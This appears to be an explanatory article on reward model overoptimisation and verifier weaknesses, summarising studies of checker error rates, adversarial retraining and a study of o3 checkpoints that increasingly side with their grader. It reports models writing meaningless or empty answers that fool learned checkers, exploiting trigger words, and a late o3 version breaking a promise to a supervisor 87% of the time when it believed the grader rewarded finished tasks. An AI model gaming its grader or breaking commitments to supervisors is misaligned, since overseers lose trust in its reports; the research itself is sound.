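In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, because having people judge every answer would have cost too much. They treated the large model's scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers it had labelled. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models, using either selection or reinforcement learning. Under both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell.

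They described the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write. For best-of-n selection,

true reward = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

and for reinforcement learning,

true reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With selection, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the selection formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

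Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, gave a higher true reward and a smaller decline. A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the reward model any more than one with 1.2 billion. This result and the finding that stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to detect can both be true, because Gao and colleagues averaged over all answers, and a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes.

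The "true" reward in this experiment came from a larger learned checker, so the curve shows how optimised answers depart from that checker's judgement rather than people's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found a similar rise and fall when models learned directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Error rates on fixed answers

Many newer checkers compare a final answer with an answer key, which serves as the reference sample. The simplest use written rules to make the comparison, and others use a language model. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for both kinds, and for a reward model that scores solutions to mathematics problems.

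| Checker | Right answers rejected (FRR) | Wrong answers accepted (FAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B, on deliberately altered answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format, such as "3 hours" where the answer key has "180 minutes". Learned checkers are more flexible, but they often accept wrong answers. AceMath-7B is an exception, though the altered answers it was tested on may have been easier to reject than a model's own mistakes.

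If a checker's errors strike at random, training has a usable signal proportional to

J = 1 − FAR − FRR

The rules in the table have a J of 0.90, and the language model has a J of 0.50. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the reward for 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but a different model's training collapsed when 30% were reversed.

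Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Another study used a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word, and the model's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The FAR on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how a checker will hold up in training, because answers that trigger an error may almost never occur ordinarily but can become the model's usual output once training rewards them.

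### The same checkers in training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on fixed answers and then used the checkers to train a model. More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but on average these checkers rejected 14% of correct answers. They therefore added a learned checker to recheck the rejected answers, first using a small language model without further training and then a version fine-tuned for checking.

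| Second checker | Share of accepted answers that were right | Share of right answers accepted | Model's best accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% |
| Small language model | 68% | 49% | 57.3% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 55.6% |

The two middle columns cover only the answers that the rules had rejected. Fine-tuning made the checker better on fixed answers but worse for training. After about 450 steps, the reward jumped, while GPT-4o, grading the same model's answers independently, accepted a shrinking share of them. The model had learned to write meaningless answers that the checker accepted.

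These answers were more like the random inputs that fooled biometric verifiers than like skilled forgeries, since they resembled neither right answers nor ordinary mistakes.

Huang and colleagues then tested the checkers on several kinds of deliberately worthless answers. The fine-tuned checker accepted 11% to 35% of them, depending on the kind. xVerify, a checker that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted about 1% at most. It also remained reliable in training, where its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Writing out the reasoning may give a misleading answer more chance to influence the verdict, but xVerify was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

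Even this better static test didn't fully predict what happened in training. The original small language model accepted 5% to 26% of the worthless answers, yet the model trained against it never exploited the weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that the trained model wasn't strong enough to find it. If so, the same checker might fail against a stronger model.

### Tests and proofs

Unit tests check a program by running it and comparing its output with the expected result, rather than by judging how the answer looks. They can still miss errors, and an attacker can exploit more of these misses by trying repeatedly. In a study of software repairs that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a repair known to be wrong that passed the tests on 18.4% of tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

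Formal proof checkers contrast most clearly with learned verifiers. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a proof that merely resembles a valid one fails. But someone has to translate the original problem into a formal statement, and Lean doesn't check the translation. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched five collections of Lean problems and flagged 4,833 possible faults. Software confirmed 398 of them, including false statements and theorems that were true for trivial reasons. Such faults can make a model's score too high or too low.

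Training against a formal checker can still reward the wrong thing. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained with Dafny, which checks whether a program meets its formal specification. The reward rose quickly from almost nothing, but later training showed signs of over-optimisation. According to the paper, the reward measured success with the checking procedure, which isn't necessarily progress on the original tasks.

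Formal checking works very well where the translation is good. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that takes a model's most common answer and rewards it only if Lean confirms it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, a model scored 35.40 when trained this way and 35.56 when trained on the known answers.

### Retraining on discovered failures

Developers can train a checker on the wrong answers that fooled it, just as they can train a signature verifier on generated signatures. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this after a model they were training collapsed into writing short, empty answers that its checker accepted. They took 20,000 answers, cut each down to an opening sentence with little content, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples.

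The retrained checkers accepted almost none of the empty answers in most tests, even though the added data contained none of the test phrases. The larger of the two still accepted about 5% of some kinds of empty answer on one set of questions. The smaller one still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, so retraining didn't simply make the checkers stricter. These results fit the prediction that training on one fake helps against others with the same flaw.

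Zhao and colleagues tested the retrained checkers only on fixed answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers also used a retrained checker to train a model. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong answers the checker accepted fell from 655 to 42, and retraining prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But the retrained checkers were still vulnerable to a new search for weaknesses, in which the researchers found answers that the checkers accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

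Retraining helps reward models too. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find answers that a reward model wrongly scores highly and adds them to its training data. This made the reward models harder to exploit, and language models trained with them did better. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that language models trained with such reward models drifted less from their starting point, and that a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. That judge is also a learned checker, so its preference is weaker evidence than human preference would be.

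Retraining a checker once is unlikely to be enough. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, explains that training against a checker shifts the behaviour it will later judge towards the cases it gets wrong. A correction therefore stops holding after the next round of training. Signature forgers can also adapt, but they are not trained against a bank's verifier.

### Does training teach models to please the grader?

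A forger who optimises a signature needs feedback on many attempts, but a model that has learned what graders usually reward might produce an answer that earns a reward on its first attempt, even from a grader that is new to it. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code while users or developers preferred another. In the other copy's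 documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure was

grader gap = how often a model uses a style when the grader prefers it − how often it does so when the other party prefers it

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. Using opposite beliefs matters because reading about a style could make a model use it more, regardless of who was said to prefer it.

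On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions did. Their responses to the other parties changed much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become more obedient.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results.

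| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test with such a grader would have suggested that training had improved the model.

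To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests. The version trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. This suggests the measure captures something real, although cheating and following the grader aren't the same. A model can cheat out of habit without considering the grader, and a model that follows its grader may behave well if the grader is good.

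The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger in some coding tests than in others. They are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but they don't show how often this happens. Højmark and colleagues also didn't measure how many wrong answers a checker would accept from the later versions. But if models do learn to tailor their answers to the grader, a checker tested on an early version's honest mistakes could face a different kind of wrong answer from a later version.
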